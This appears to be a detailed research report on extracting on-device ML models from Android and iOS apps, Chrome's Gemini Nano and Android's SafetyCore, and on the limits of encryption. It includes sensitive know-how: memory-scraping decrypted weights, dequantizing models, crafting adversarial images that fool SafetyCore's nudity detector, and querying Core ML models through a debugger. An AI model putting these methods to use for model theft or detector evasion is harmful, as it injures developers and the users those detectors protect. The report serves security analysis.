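Sun and colleagues tested the program on 219 apps that contained machine learning and 219 that did not. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 apps, all of which used uncommon frameworks. They give the miss rate as 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 apps. The program missed 14% of the 219 apps it should have found, so the true number of apps with models was probably somewhat higher than their count.

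### Recognising encryption by entropy

ModelXRay judged whether a developer had encrypted a file by its entropy, a measure of how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values. If p_i is the share of bytes with the value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and lies between 0 and 8. A file that repeats a single value scores 0, one that uses 16 values equally often scores 4, and one that uses all 256 equally often scores 8. Good encryption produces bytes that look random, so an encrypted file scores close to 8. Unencrypted models from the 360 store typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold at 7.99, the average score of the encrypted files they had sampled.

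The test requires neither the key nor knowledge of the cipher, so it suits a search of thousands of apps. It can miss encrypted models and also flag unencrypted ones. Compression also raises entropy, and although ModelXRay excluded the compressed file types it recognised, it would classify an unfamiliar one as encrypted. When the researchers later examined 23 Google Play apps that had passed the test, they found that two did not use encryption.

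Small encrypted files can score below the 7.99 threshold. Even a random 8 KB file scores only about 7.98 on average, because it has too few bytes to spread quite evenly over the 256 possible values. A random file must be about 18 KB to reach 7.99. Weakly encrypted files can also score too low. A model with 90% of its weights set to zero, encrypted in ECB mode as in the previous section's example, would score about 7.8, and ModelXRay would count it as unprotected.

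In *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2024) used the same threshold and checked 50 of the files that exceeded it. None of the 50 would open in a model viewer or load in the official software. This is expected of encrypted files, but files in a proprietary format might fail in the same way.

### Readable models in 41% of apps

ModelXRay found 1,468 apps with models on the device, 3.1% of the collection. The conference slides by Sun and colleagues break the result down by store:

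| Store | Apps collected | Apps with models | Apps that encrypt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 47 (26%) |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 78 (49%) |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 741 (66%) |
| Total | 46,753 | 1,468 | 866 (59%) |

The other 602 apps, 41% of those with models, shipped their models in readable form, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. Another 109 apps contained a machine-learning library but no model, and Sun and colleagues concluded that they must download their models when they run.

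Many apps contain several models. Of 6,522 models in total, 4,254 (65%) had no protection. Sun and colleagues report this share as 77%, which may refer to distinct models, counting each file once even if several apps include it. By that count, 23% of the models in Google Play apps and 26% of those in Chinese apps had protection.

Sun and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may be more aware of theft or face a greater risk of it. Their breakdown by framework suggests a simpler reason. More than 79% of the apps that used software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face-recognition tools, had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those that used Google's TensorFlow or Tencent's NCNN. Some commercial libraries come with model encryption built in, while developers who train their own models and package them with an open framework have to add it separately.

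Buying models in this way also means many apps contain the same file. Only 22% of the encrypted models were unique to one app. The most widely shared model appeared in 81 apps. It was a SenseTime model for liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person rather than a photograph.

### Finding the decrypted model in memory

For the second stage, the researchers acted as a device owner who controls the phone. They chose 82 apps that appeared to have encrypted models, installed them on their own phones where possible, and tried to start the feature that used the model. A second program, ModelXtractor, monitored the app's memory while it ran. Of the 82 apps, 23 were a random half of the 47 Google Play apps with encrypted models. The other 59 came from the Chinese stores, chosen for the popularity of their models and the variety of the apps.

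The app decrypts the model as it would for any user, so the researchers only have to identify the decrypted model among the other data in memory.

That is easy if the model has a well-known format. Many formats include descriptive names for the network's layers, such as "conv1", and TensorFlow Lite files carry a version mark. Nearly half of all apps with deep-learning models in recent years used TensorFlow Lite, according to *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting models after their release.

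When a model's format is unfamiliar, the size of a memory block helps locate the model. Programmers usually reserve a block as large as the encrypted file to hold the decrypted copy, so a block of exactly that size probably contains the model. To confirm a find, the researchers compared sizes and tried to open the file with public model viewers.

The researchers usually searched an app's memory just before the app freed it. They found 12 of the 15 recovered models described individually at this point, so those apps had not erased the weights after use. Erasing them would only have forced the researchers to search earlier, while the model was running. The Google model studied in *Breaking SafetyCore* was a readable file in storage, so recovering it required no memory search.

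The work took less than an hour for an app that loaded its models at startup, such as an AI camera, but could take several hours for apps that required registration. The researchers limited themselves to two hours per app and kept their tools simple to show what a knowledgeable attacker without exceptional skill could do.

### A success rate of 66%, and of what

The abstract states that the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that protect them. A reader could easily take this to mean 66% of the 866 protected apps, but the researchers tested only 82 of those and got the model to run in only 29. They recovered a model from 18 of the 29. Depending on the comparison, the result looks very different:

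| Apps affected | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 29 apps in which the model ran | 62% |
| 18 | 82 apps selected for the test | 22% |
| 347 | 866 apps with encrypted models | 40% |

The 66% appears to come from a counting error. The breakdown by framework adds up to 19 successes among 30 apps, probably because it counts one app under two frameworks. Dividing 19 by 29 gives 66%.

The 347 apps are those that contain any of the 18 recovered models. The researchers did not run all 347. Because the encrypted files were identical, they could infer that one decrypted copy exposed the model in every app that used it. A single model for the Caffe framework affected 79 apps, and 11 SenseTime models affected 186. (Sun and colleagues give the overall share as 43%, but 347 out of 866 is 40%.)

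Neither the 62% nor the 40% is an estimate of the chance of extracting a model from an arbitrary protected app. The researchers favoured apps whose models seemed easy to extract, and the 59 Chinese apps covered 15 of the 45 most widely reused models, which made the number of affected apps larger than a random choice would have. The half of the Google Play apps chosen at random gives a fairer figure. The researchers recovered models from 9 of those 23 apps (39%), or 9 of 20 after excluding three that turned out to have no encryption or no machine learning.

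If a vendor encrypts a licensed model separately for each customer, a thief can't find all the apps that use it by comparing encrypted files. But the decrypted model would be the same in every app, so a copy taken from one would still be just as useful to a competitor.

### Extra layers of encryption

Some developers had gone further than encrypting the model file, and still lost the model.

One app used a text-recognition kit from Anyline, which encrypted both the model and the JavaScript code that decrypted and ran it. The researchers' usual method failed because the model ran in a web page inside the app, where JavaScript manages its own memory. They instead saved a copy of the app's memory, found the TensorFlow model in it, and recovered the weights.

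A loan app had two SenseTime models, one for reading identity cards and one for liveness detection. The researchers captured six blocks of memory but found only two encrypted files in the app. When decrypted, one file was an archive of several models, each of which was also encrypted. The researchers found a readable version of one of these models in another block of memory. The second layer of encryption caused some confusion, but the app had to remove both layers before it could use the model.

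The developer of one malware detector encrypted the model's list of input features but left the model itself readable. The model judges an app by more than 1,000 features, such as the permissions the app requests, and is useless to anyone who doesn't know which input each feature belongs to. But the detector has to decrypt the list to use it, and the researchers recovered the list after decryption.

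### Why some apps resisted

The researchers could not get the model to run in 53 of the 82 apps. Some would not install on the test phones, and others blocked the monitoring tools. Many Chinese apps required a phone number from a particular region, and a large number were banking or loan apps that required a local bank account before starting the model. Only 16 of the 59 Chinese apps ran a model in the tests.

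In 11 apps, the model ran but the researchers could not recover it. They attribute this to the limits of their tools, which could miss a model if the app managed its memory in an unusual way or kept the model loaded for the whole test. They could not recover a model from any of the three apps that used Tencent's NCNN framework. NCNN can strip the readable text out of a model file, which may have removed the names that their program searched for.

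These obstacles come from unusual formats and memory handling, not from the strength of the encryption. They delay an attacker until someone works out the details, which may be worth the effort for a model that goes out of date within a year. They protect less well once an attacker has studied one app, because other apps with the same library will behave the same way.

### What a stolen model is worth

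Sun and colleagues estimated the loss from a stolen model by the licence fees a thief would avoid. Face++, a Chinese vendor of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. A licence for up to 10,000 devices that had to register online cost $10,000.

They also estimated the cost of developing a comparable model, taking as an example a collection of 750,000 face images:

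| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Labelling the images | $9,000 |
| Five engineers for a year | $725,000 |
| Storage and computing for a year | $38,040 |
| Total | $772,040 |

Salaries account for 94% of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the team's size and how long it works. Sun and colleagues' headline figure of "millions of dollars" includes lost customers and market share, for which they had no data from the companies, and they acknowledge that their analysis is subjective. The licence prices are stronger evidence, since a competitor who would otherwise have bought a licence saves at least that much.

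Someone can run a vendor's protected model inside another app without breaking the encryption, by copying the vendor's library and licence file. An app that uses the model usually contains this file, which the library checks before it decrypts the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of apps from different companies using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They consider illegal use likely, although related companies might share a licence legitimately. A vendor can prevent unauthorised reuse only by tying the licence to something a copier lacks, such as the app's identity or an online check.

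Model theft could also harm the app's users. Liveness detection appeared in 872 apps, 59% of those with models, and more than 100 apps used on-device models for banking or loans. Someone with a copy of the liveness model can test fake videos against it in private until one passes, then apply for a loan in another person's name. Sun and colleagues did not attempt this attack.

The researchers told 12 companies, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, about the leaks, and five replied. Two had not known about the leak or its consequences. Two others knew but had no practical solution, and one was waiting for hardware support. The fifth, which already encrypted its models, began internal discussions about better protection.

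### Measurements since 2020

Later studies give very different figures for how common encryption is, largely because they look for models in different ways.

Nayan and colleagues ran ModelXRay on their 210,000 apps from 2020 to 2023. Of 16,500 models, 48.8% were readable, compared with 65% in the earlier study. Counting each distinct model once lowers the share to 33.8%, because readable models appeared in about eight apps each and protected ones in about four. In the earlier study, protected models seem to have appeared in more apps each than readable ones. Many of the readable models in the newer collection may be public ones that developers copy freely and have no need to protect.

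These numbers suggest that encryption has become more common, but the two collections come from different mixes of app stores, and Nayan and colleagues saw the share of readable models rise during their own study period. They call their results consistent with the 34% to 76% they quote from the earlier study, but that range describes shares of apps in individual stores, while their own figures are shares of models.

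Li and colleagues found far less encryption. They identified 56,682 apps with AI features among 7.3 million in a research archive, and only 520 models scored above 7.99. They report this as 0.25% of the models, which implies a total of about 208,000, but it would be 2.2% of the 23,466 models they mention elsewhere. Perhaps they counted every copy in one place and distinct models in the other. Both percentages are far below the 35% and 51% that follow from the other two studies. Encrypted models are also harder to identify as models, so a search that relies on familiar file names or formats would tend to miss them.

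| Study | Apps searched | Models that appear encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753, about 2020 | 35% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000, from 2020 to 2023 | 51% |
| Li and colleagues | 7.3 million | 0.25% or 2.2% |

### Attempts to repeat the extraction

The memory test has worked less well in later research than the search of app packages. Nayan and colleagues tried its tool, ModelXtractor, on ten encrypted models without success, although they list the original project as reproducible. Only 27 of their distinct models were both encrypted and in one of the two formats that the tool handles. They met the same obstacles as the original team and also had difficulty telling where a model began and ended in memory. They expect this difficulty to get worse as new frameworks appear.

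Ruimin Sun worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the ten failures. Chance may partly explain them. The original team succeeded with 22% of all the apps it selected, and at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 8% of the time. The 62% success rate doesn't apply here because it leaves out the apps whose models never ran.

Both teams failed most often at getting the app to run its model, a step that other researchers have automated. Nayan and colleagues describe a tool by Deng and colleagues that analyses an app's code to find the sequence of taps that leads to the model, but the tool's code is not public. *DEMISTIFY* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) isolates the parts of an app that prepare the input and run the model, then generates scripts that use them. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular Google Play apps that had models on the device,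 or 82.7%. Those apps include some that shipped their models in readable form, so the figure does not measure how often encryption fails.

Nayan and colleagues doubt the value of a stolen model partly because a thief who has only the weights must work out what input the model expects and what its output means. This reason is weaker if the thief can also run the app's own code for preparing the input, because the thief then does not have to work these things out.

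In a July 2026 survey of attacks on models in mobile apps, Huang, Zheng and colleagues call stealing the models "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and frameworks. They judge attacks on a running app to be practical on the attacker's own phone and much harder on someone else's. The time an attacker needs therefore depends mostly on how unusual the app is, and an attacker who owns the phone can take as long as necessary.

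## Gemini Nano and SafetyCore: Google models shipped without encryption

Google ships two widely installed models, apparently without encryption. Gemini Nano is a small language model that Chrome downloads to desktop computers. SafetyCore is an Android service that uses an image model to detect nudity. An attacker who copies Gemini Nano gets a product that Google has not released. An attacker can also copy the SafetyCore model and use it to fool the detector on other people's phones.

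### The 4 GB file in Chrome

In spring 2026, Chrome users noticed a large file called weights.bin on their computers. A reporter deleted it from a Mac, and Chrome restored it several minutes later, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. The file is Gemini Nano, which Google has offered in Chrome since 2024, according to Google's statement in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). It powers scam detection and functions that websites can call, without sending the user's data to Google's servers. Users can turn it off in Chrome's settings, which removes the file and stops further downloads. Google later confirmed that the models take up about 4 GB and that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to download them, according to Kerns (2026) in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*.

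Chrome tests the computer's graphics chip and picks a model variant, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Every update is a full download because the weights can differ greatly between versions. The developer blog post *You can finally use the new Prompt API* (adsm-dev, May 2026) gives sizes of 4.27 GB for the version that runs on the graphics chip and 2.86 GB for the one that runs on the main processor. Chrome also downloads a signed list of hashes, short fingerprints of the files, to verify the installation. This protects against altered files, as an authentication tag does, but does not hide the weights.

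Google has published the weights of its Gemma models but not those of Gemini Nano. Outside developers still ran the Gemini Nano file from a test version of Chrome 128 in other software, and similar projects worked until about Chrome 135, according to Gariépy in *Inside Chrome's / Edge's silent 4GB AI install*. When Gariépy examined Chrome 147 in 2026, the file was still in TensorFlow Lite's format. But nobody had publicly confirmed running that version outside Chrome, because Google had rearranged the files and tied the format more closely to its own software. The weights were therefore probably still readable but harder to use.

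The evidence for newer versions is indirect. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) reports that model files copied into another profile still worked in Chrome 156 and 157, and that Google declined to change this because Chrome's security model excludes programs already running with the user's rights. Chrome evidently does not tie the model to one profile. The file could still be encrypted, since an encrypted file would also work after copying if every copy of Chrome contained the key.

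### The SafetyCore model

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024. It runs on Android 9 and later, and apps can use it to classify images, according to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*. Google Messages uses it to blur nude images and show a warning, though users can still choose to view the image. The feature is on by default for supervised users and signed-in teenagers, and off for everyone else, according to Engadget's *Google Messages starts rolling out sensitive content warnings for nude images*.

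Victor Guyomard, Mathis Mauvisseau and Marie Paindavoine of Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, wrote *Breaking SafetyCore*. They examined SafetyCore on a Pixel 6 phone and found its model as a readable TensorFlow Lite file among the files the service had downloaded.

The file included the network's structure as well as its weights, so the researchers could infer what the model did. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and produces four scores. When the researchers tried explicit images, some scores rose above 0.5, while the scores for harmless images stayed below.

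Before they could attack the model, they had to undo its quantization, which stores weights as small whole numbers to save space. SafetyCore uses 8-bit numbers. For a weight w, the stored number is

q = round(w / s + z)

where the scale s and the zero point z are settings stored with the model. Results outside the 8-bit range move to its nearest end. To get an approximate weight back, anyone with the file can calculate

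w ≈ s × (q − z)

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7, and converting it back gives 0.14. Rounding changes a weight by at most half the scale, here 0.01. The phone needs the scale and the zero point to run the model, so a developer cannot leave them out. The researchers saw no significant difference between the original model and their full-precision approximation.

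### How the weights help to fool a detector

An adversarial input is one altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. To find a good alteration, an attacker uses the gradient, which describes how the model's output changes when each input number changes a little. Anyone with the model's weights and structure can calculate it. Model formats used on phones usually do not support this calculation, so the researchers converted the model first.

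A much simpler model shows why this information matters. An image of SafetyCore's input size contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose the model multiplies each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the products. The attacker may change each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. An attacker who knows the weights can make every change push the total in the same direction, which moves it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If a detector converts the total into a probability with the usual sigmoid function, a shift of 15 can move that probability from 50% to almost 100%. Real networks are more complicated, but many small coordinated changes can mislead them too.

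An attacker without the weights can build a substitute model, find an alteration that fools it, and hope the same alteration fools the original. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) compared this approach with converting the extracted model itself, which the SafetyCore researchers later did with the same tool. Converting the model raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03%, with alterations 100 times smaller.

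The researchers altered three harmless images until the extracted SafetyCore model classified them as explicit. They then sent the images to an Android phone, and Google Messages blurred all three. The same method can also make the model classify an explicit image as harmless, but the researchers did not publish an example, for ethical reasons.

Three images are too few to give a success rate. The conditions also favoured the attack, since the images already had the model's input size and had not been through lossy compression, which would have removed part of the alteration. Still, the test shows that an attack prepared on a copy of the model can work in the real app. The researchers argue that the same attack threatens every Android phone because all the phones share one model. A new version of the model might recognise the old altered images correctly, but an attacker could take the new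 file and prepare new images.

They also attempted model inversion, which uses a model to reconstruct typical examples of its training data. Doing this with a nudity detector could seriously breach privacy, but the attempt failed. They attribute the failure to the variety of the training images and the overlap between the model's categories.

A successful bypass could soon affect more apps. In September 2026, Google was preparing to connect SafetyCore to Android's Photo Picker, the screen many apps use to select images, according to Android Authority's *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (2026).

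### Would encryption have prevented this?

*Breaking SafetyCore* argues that encrypting the model file would have stopped the researchers from recognising it by its format, but not from capturing the model with root access as it loaded. They did not have to capture SafetyCore's model this way, so their argument is based on how such software generally works.

Their employer, Skyld AI, profits if developers conclude that ordinary encryption is not enough. However, Sun and colleagues worked independently of Skyld AI, and their memory tests support the same conclusion. Some apps did resist the tests, and that resistance at least delays an attacker.

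Delaying extraction is less useful for a detector than for a product that a company wants to keep from competitors, because an attacker who extracts the model once, from their own phone, can then prepare images to use against everyone else. Encrypting SafetyCore would have limited the attack to people able to extract the model and anyone they shared it with.

Google could also make the detector harder to fool with adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. This would help even after someone had copied the weights, although the researchers note that it often makes the model perform worse overall and does not remove the problem completely.

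### Reasons to leave a model readable

*On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) describes how Google's software runs Gemini Nano and other language models on hundreds of millions of devices. The paper does not discuss encryption, but several of the constraints it describes are reasons not to encrypt the model weights.

One is memory. Several features share a single copy of the model, and each adds a small set of task-specific weights. The software can also map the model file directly into memory, which it could not do if the weights had to be decrypted first. According to adsm-dev, Chrome offers the CPU version on computers with about 16 GB of RAM. At 2.86 GB, that version would take up nearly a fifth of the RAM.

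Decryption speed also matters, especially on older devices. Decrypting 4.27 GB would take about half a second at the rate Wang and colleagues measured, but more than five minutes at the rate of Verma's Android code. Google also has to support several operating systems and many kinds of chip, so it would need a fast decryption method and a safe place for the key on each.

Google now has less to lose if someone copies Gemini Nano. In April 2026, it released Gemma 4 under an open licence and announced that this was the base model for Gemini Nano 4 (McCullough, 2026, *Gemma 4*). By late August, Google had listed the first phones with the new version, according to *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026). Chrome may also move to Gemma 4. PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting in a test version that runs the browser's built-in AI on Gemma 4, and Google's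 *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* gives developers instructions for testing it. A thief could still learn how Google adapted the public model for phones, but most of the value is in the base model, which anyone can download legally. Microsoft's Edge browser uses Phi-4-mini, whose weights are already public, so encrypting that file would protect very little.

Chrome's scam detection is a possible exception, because a scammer with the weights could test pages against it. Dejan's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* describes how the instructions for this check could be read from another file on disk. The instructions ask Gemini Nano which brand a web page represents and what the page is for, and a separate step then judges the page. For users who have turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection, Google's servers may make the final decision, according to Gariépy. A scammer therefore cannot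 test a page against the whole check using only a copy of the model. Encrypting the weights would add little protection, since a scammer can already test pages in an ordinary copy of Chrome.

The technical reasons for skipping encryption are weaker for SafetyCore. Its structure resembles that of ResNet, a family of image models, and ResNet-50, a common version, takes up about 25 MB in 8-bit form. Even Verma's slow code would decrypt that in about two seconds. The service also runs only on Android, which has its own system for protecting keys. But people have good reason to want to know how software that examines their private pictures works, and outside researchers can check a readable model. Encryption would make that harder and do little to stop someone determined to evade the detector.

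### What encryption changes in law

Encrypting a file can give a company a legal claim that it would not have if the file were readable. In the US, 17 U.S.C. 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, which includes decrypting an encrypted work without the copyright owner's authority. The statute also forbids supplying tools designed primarily for circumvention. The European Union has similar rules.

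Someone who copies an unencrypted file has probably not circumvented an access control. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a US appeals court found that a printer's check for genuine toner cartridges did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software from its memory. A defendant might make the same argument about decrypted weights in RAM, but it would be weaker because the company encrypted the stored file and the device's owner needs root access to read the memory.

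Section 1201 covers only copyrighted works, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify. US copyright requires a human author and some creativity, but training software calculates the weights, and no person chooses the individual numbers. Companies can argue that people choose the training data and the method, or that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright can protect. If weights do not qualify, decrypting a file that contains only weights may not violate section 1201. A company could strengthen its position by encrypting original program code together with the weights.

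Trade secret protection does not depend on copyright, but the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Encryption helps to show this, which would be much harder for a company that puts a readable file on millions of computers. US trade secret law generally permits reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product, so companies often prohibit it in their licence terms.

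These rules can also affect researchers. Section 1201 has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but they have conditions, so someone who wants to test an encrypted detector may need legal advice first. The researchers who examined SafetyCore had no encryption to circumvent.

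## Apple's Core ML model encryption

Since 2020, app developers have been able to encrypt their models through Apple's Core ML, with Apple managing the keys. Pastuszak (2026) analysed the scheme for the security firm SecuRing in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. He did not recover the key, but he could still run a protected model on chosen inputs through the app that contained it. By comparison, Google shipped Gemini Nano and the SafetyCore model without apparent encryption.

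### From the developer's computer to the phone

Developers build iPhone apps in Xcode, Apple's programming software. A conference session, Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), explains how encryption fits into that work:

1. **Create a key.** Xcode requests a key for the developer's team. Apple's server generates it, keeps it and sends back a copy, which Xcode saves as a file next to the model.
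2. **Compile and encrypt.** Xcode converts the model into the compiled form that Core ML runs, then encrypts that form. For a model inside the app package, the developer only has to add one build setting, according to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*.
3. **Ship.** The encrypted model travels inside the app, or the phone downloads it separately from Apple's servers.
4. **Fetch the key.** When the app first loads the model, the operating system gets the key from Apple and stores it on the device.
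5. **Decrypt.** Core ML decrypts the model into memory, and the file in storage stays encrypted.

An app loads an encrypted model the same way as any other, but it also has to handle a failure to fetch the decryption key. According to an answer in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the phone fetches the key when the app loads the model, not when the user installs the app. If someone installs the app at home and first uses the feature that needs the model on a plane without internet access, the feature won't work. The app can reduce this risk by loading the model once as soon as the user opens the app.

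After that first load, the phone never needs to fetch the key again, whereas Verma's Android app had to request it from its server every time. The model can therefore work offline, but the developer can no longer cut off a customer by refusing to send the key.

The developer also has to trust Apple, which holds the key and distributes the encrypted file. The developer keeps a copy of the key too, and Apple suggests that teams share the key file through a secure repository. Anyone who obtained that file could decrypt every copy of the model without attacking a phone.

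Encrypted models sometimes fail to load. *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, another forum post, reports that an encrypted model loaded on MacBook Airs with Apple's M2 and M4 chips but not on a 2019 Intel MacBook Air, which could load the unencrypted version. In *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error*, developers describe encrypted models that failed to load from a framework (a separate bundle of code inside the app) but worked once moved to the app's main folder.

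The error message in that thread shows that an operating system function, mremap_encrypted, failed. The function's name suggests that the system maps the encrypted file into memory and decrypts it there, perhaps in portions as the app needs them. If so, the system could discard decrypted portions when memory runs short and decrypt them again later, instead of writing readable weights to swap.

### Where the search for the key ended

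An encrypted Core ML model is easy to recognise. Pastuszak found a folder for encryption information inside it, and the unreadable files start with a fixed marker. To identify one, a researcher would not need the entropy test that Sun and colleagues used on Android apps.

The developer's key file showed that Apple uses AES-128, whose key is half as long as that of AES-256 but still far too long to guess. Apple also adds 80 bytes to the front of the compiled model before encrypting it, then replaces the encrypted version of those bytes with the original. This makes decryption slightly more complicated, but someone with the key could undo it.

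The main obstacle was FairPlay, the copy protection system that Apple developed for music and now also uses for films and apps. It handles both key delivery and decryption. Apple has heavily obfuscated the code, deliberately making it hard to follow. Pastuszak could see that the phone's request to Apple identifies the key, the model and the developer's team, and considered whether changing the request might make the server send the bare key. But the code that builds the requests was too obscure to imitate. The phone stores the signed key it receives, and an equally obscure mechanism controls access to it.

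The article describes one consultant's attempt and does not include how long it took. The attempt shows that the key is hard to get but does not prove that nobody can get it.

Pastuszak then turned from the key to the running app. A debugger can pause a program and let its user inspect or change the program's data. Pastuszak used one to find where the app requested a prediction from Core ML, then made the same request with other inputs. Core ML returned predictions because it could not distinguish these requests from genuine ones. Pastuszak calls the method ugly, but it makes other people's encrypted models usable.

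iPhones normally prevent a debugger from attaching to an app from the App Store, so the method presumably requires a jailbroken phone or something close to it. That makes this attacker the device owner with root access. Pastuszak does not report searching the app's memory for the decrypted weights, as Sun and colleagues did on Android, so the analysis leaves open whether an owner could also extract the model from an iPhone.

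### Secret weights and a usable model

Core ML's encryption kept the weights secret in this test, but did not stop someone from using the model in ways the developer never intended. What an attacker gains from use alone depends on the aim:

| Aim | With a copy of the weights | With only the running app |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on any input | Yes, on any suitable machine | Yes, on a phone that has the app |
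| Build the model into a rival product | Yes | Hardly |
| Train the model further | Yes | No |
| Find inputs that fool the model | By calculation | By trial, with many queries |
| Train a copy on the answers | Yes | Yes |

Core ML model encryption gives developers useful protection against competitors, because a rival cannot sell an app that requires each customer to install the original developer's app and attach a debugger to it.

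Encryption helps less with a detector, because an attacker can test fake videos against a liveness check through the running app without the weights. Keeping the weights secret does slow a more systematic attack. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient for an image in a single step, while one without them can change one number in the image at a time and watch the result. An image of SafetyCore's input size has 150,528 numbers, so at 20 milliseconds per query one such gradient would take about 50 minutes. Attackers can estimate the gradient with fewer queries, so the real delay would be shorter.

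This difficulty is greater for models than for copy-protected films. A film shows every viewer the same pictures, while a model gives a new answer to each new input, and those answers contain part of what its maker paid for.

### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation uses those answers to copy the model. An attacker collects inputs of the kind the model handles, records its answers, and trains a substitute to give similar ones. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers often work in rounds, using earlier answers to choose more informative inputs. Researchers measure the copy's success by its fidelity, or how closely its answers match the original's.

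A substitute model trained on a classifier's answers learns more from them if they include scores. For example, if a flower classifier labels a photograph "dahlia" and also returns scores of 0.70 for dahlia, 0.25 for hibiscus and 0.05 for a third flower, the substitute also learns how much this dahlia looks like a hibiscus. If the app doesn't need the scores, developers can build a model that returns only the label.

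Zhao and colleagues write that a company running a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious queries, alter the answers slightly, and restrict access. An app that runs the model offline on a phone sends the company no queries to watch. The developer could have the app count queries, but a counter in the app's code would miss an attacker who calls the prediction function directly, as Pastuszak did. Core ML itself would have to count the queries, and Apple's 2020 session describes no query limit.

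A phone's owner can quickly run the 10,000 queries that Nayan and colleagues thought would give an attacker away. If an image model takes 20 milliseconds per query, 10,000 queries would take three minutes and 20 seconds, and a million would take under six hours.

A language model answers much more slowly. At 20 tokens per second and 500 tokens per answer, one phone would produce about 3,500 answers a day. Collecting 100,000 answers would take about a month, or three days with ten phones. The attacker also needs a model to train, although public language models are a good starting point.

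Zhao and colleagues cite research that used minimal resources to reproduce performance similar to that of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model that the company ran on its own servers. The result should carry over to local models, at least those about as hard to copy, because an offline owner faces fewer restrictions on queries. However, Zhao and colleagues also note that current theory cannot determine how hard a given model is to copy, so developers have no formula for a safe number of queries.

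Distillation can save an attacker less than it seems to, because it mainly spares them the labelling of training data. Sun and colleagues estimated that labelling made up only about 1% of the cost of a face-recognition model. An attacker who copies the weights also avoids nearly all the other costs, while one who distills the model still has to pay people to design and train their own. Distillation saves more when labels need expert judgement, as with medical images.

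A developer can at least try to recognise a copy later. Zhao and colleagues include watermarking among the defences. For example, the developer trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspicious product gives the same answers. This helps in a legal dispute if the unusual answers survive distillation.

### Loading from memory at the cost of speed

Some developers want to manage the encryption themselves, for example to deliver keys from their own server. One complained about the result in a June 2026 post on Apple's forum, *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*. The developer's app downloads a model encrypted with AES-GCM and decrypts it in memory, using a key from the device's keychain, the system's protected store for passwords and keys. It then passes the decrypted data to a Core ML function that accepts a model from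 memory.

The model stores its weights in a separate file from its description, as larger models often do. Loading it from memory gave correct predictions, but each one was far slower than with a compiled model on the same device and settings. The post gives no timings. The faster alternative is to write the decrypted model to a temporary folder, have Core ML compile it, load the compiled version and delete the files. This breaks the RAM-only rule while the files exist, and possibly for longer, because deleting a file does not immediately erase its contents.

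The developer also noticed that the app had to keep the decrypted data in memory while the model was in use; otherwise, the predictions became meaningless or the app crashed. Core ML apparently reads the weights from the app's memory instead of making a copy. An attacker with root access could therefore read the decrypted weights the whole time the model is in use.

In another attempt, the developer labelled the weights exactly as the model description refers to them. Core ML found them but failed to compile the model, giving an error that a program in memory must not refer to a weight file. The developer asked Apple whether the slowdown was inherent and whether any supported method could load such a model from memory at full speed. Apple had not replied in the thread by 24 June 2026.

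Apple's built-in encryption avoids the temporary files because Xcode compiles the model before encrypting it. It is less clear whether the encrypted model also runs at full speed. Pastuszak lists full optimisation for Apple's chips as an advantage of unencrypted models but gives no measurements.

### Why accelerators complicate RAM-only loading

The slowdown probably has to do with how a model reaches the fast parts of the chip. Besides the main processor, Apple's chips have a graphics processor and the Neural Engine, which is built for neural networks. The developer had allowed Core ML to use all three.

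Before an accelerator can run a model stored in a general file format, software has to translate the model into instructions for that particular chip and arrange the weights in the order the chip reads them. Suppose an accelerator multiplies blocks of 16 × 16 weights, and a file stores a matrix with 4,096 columns row by row. Each row of a block then starts 4,096 weights after the previous one, so the software rearranges the matrix to put each block's 256 weights next to each other. It may also change how it stores the numbers and divide the layers between the main processor and the accelerators.

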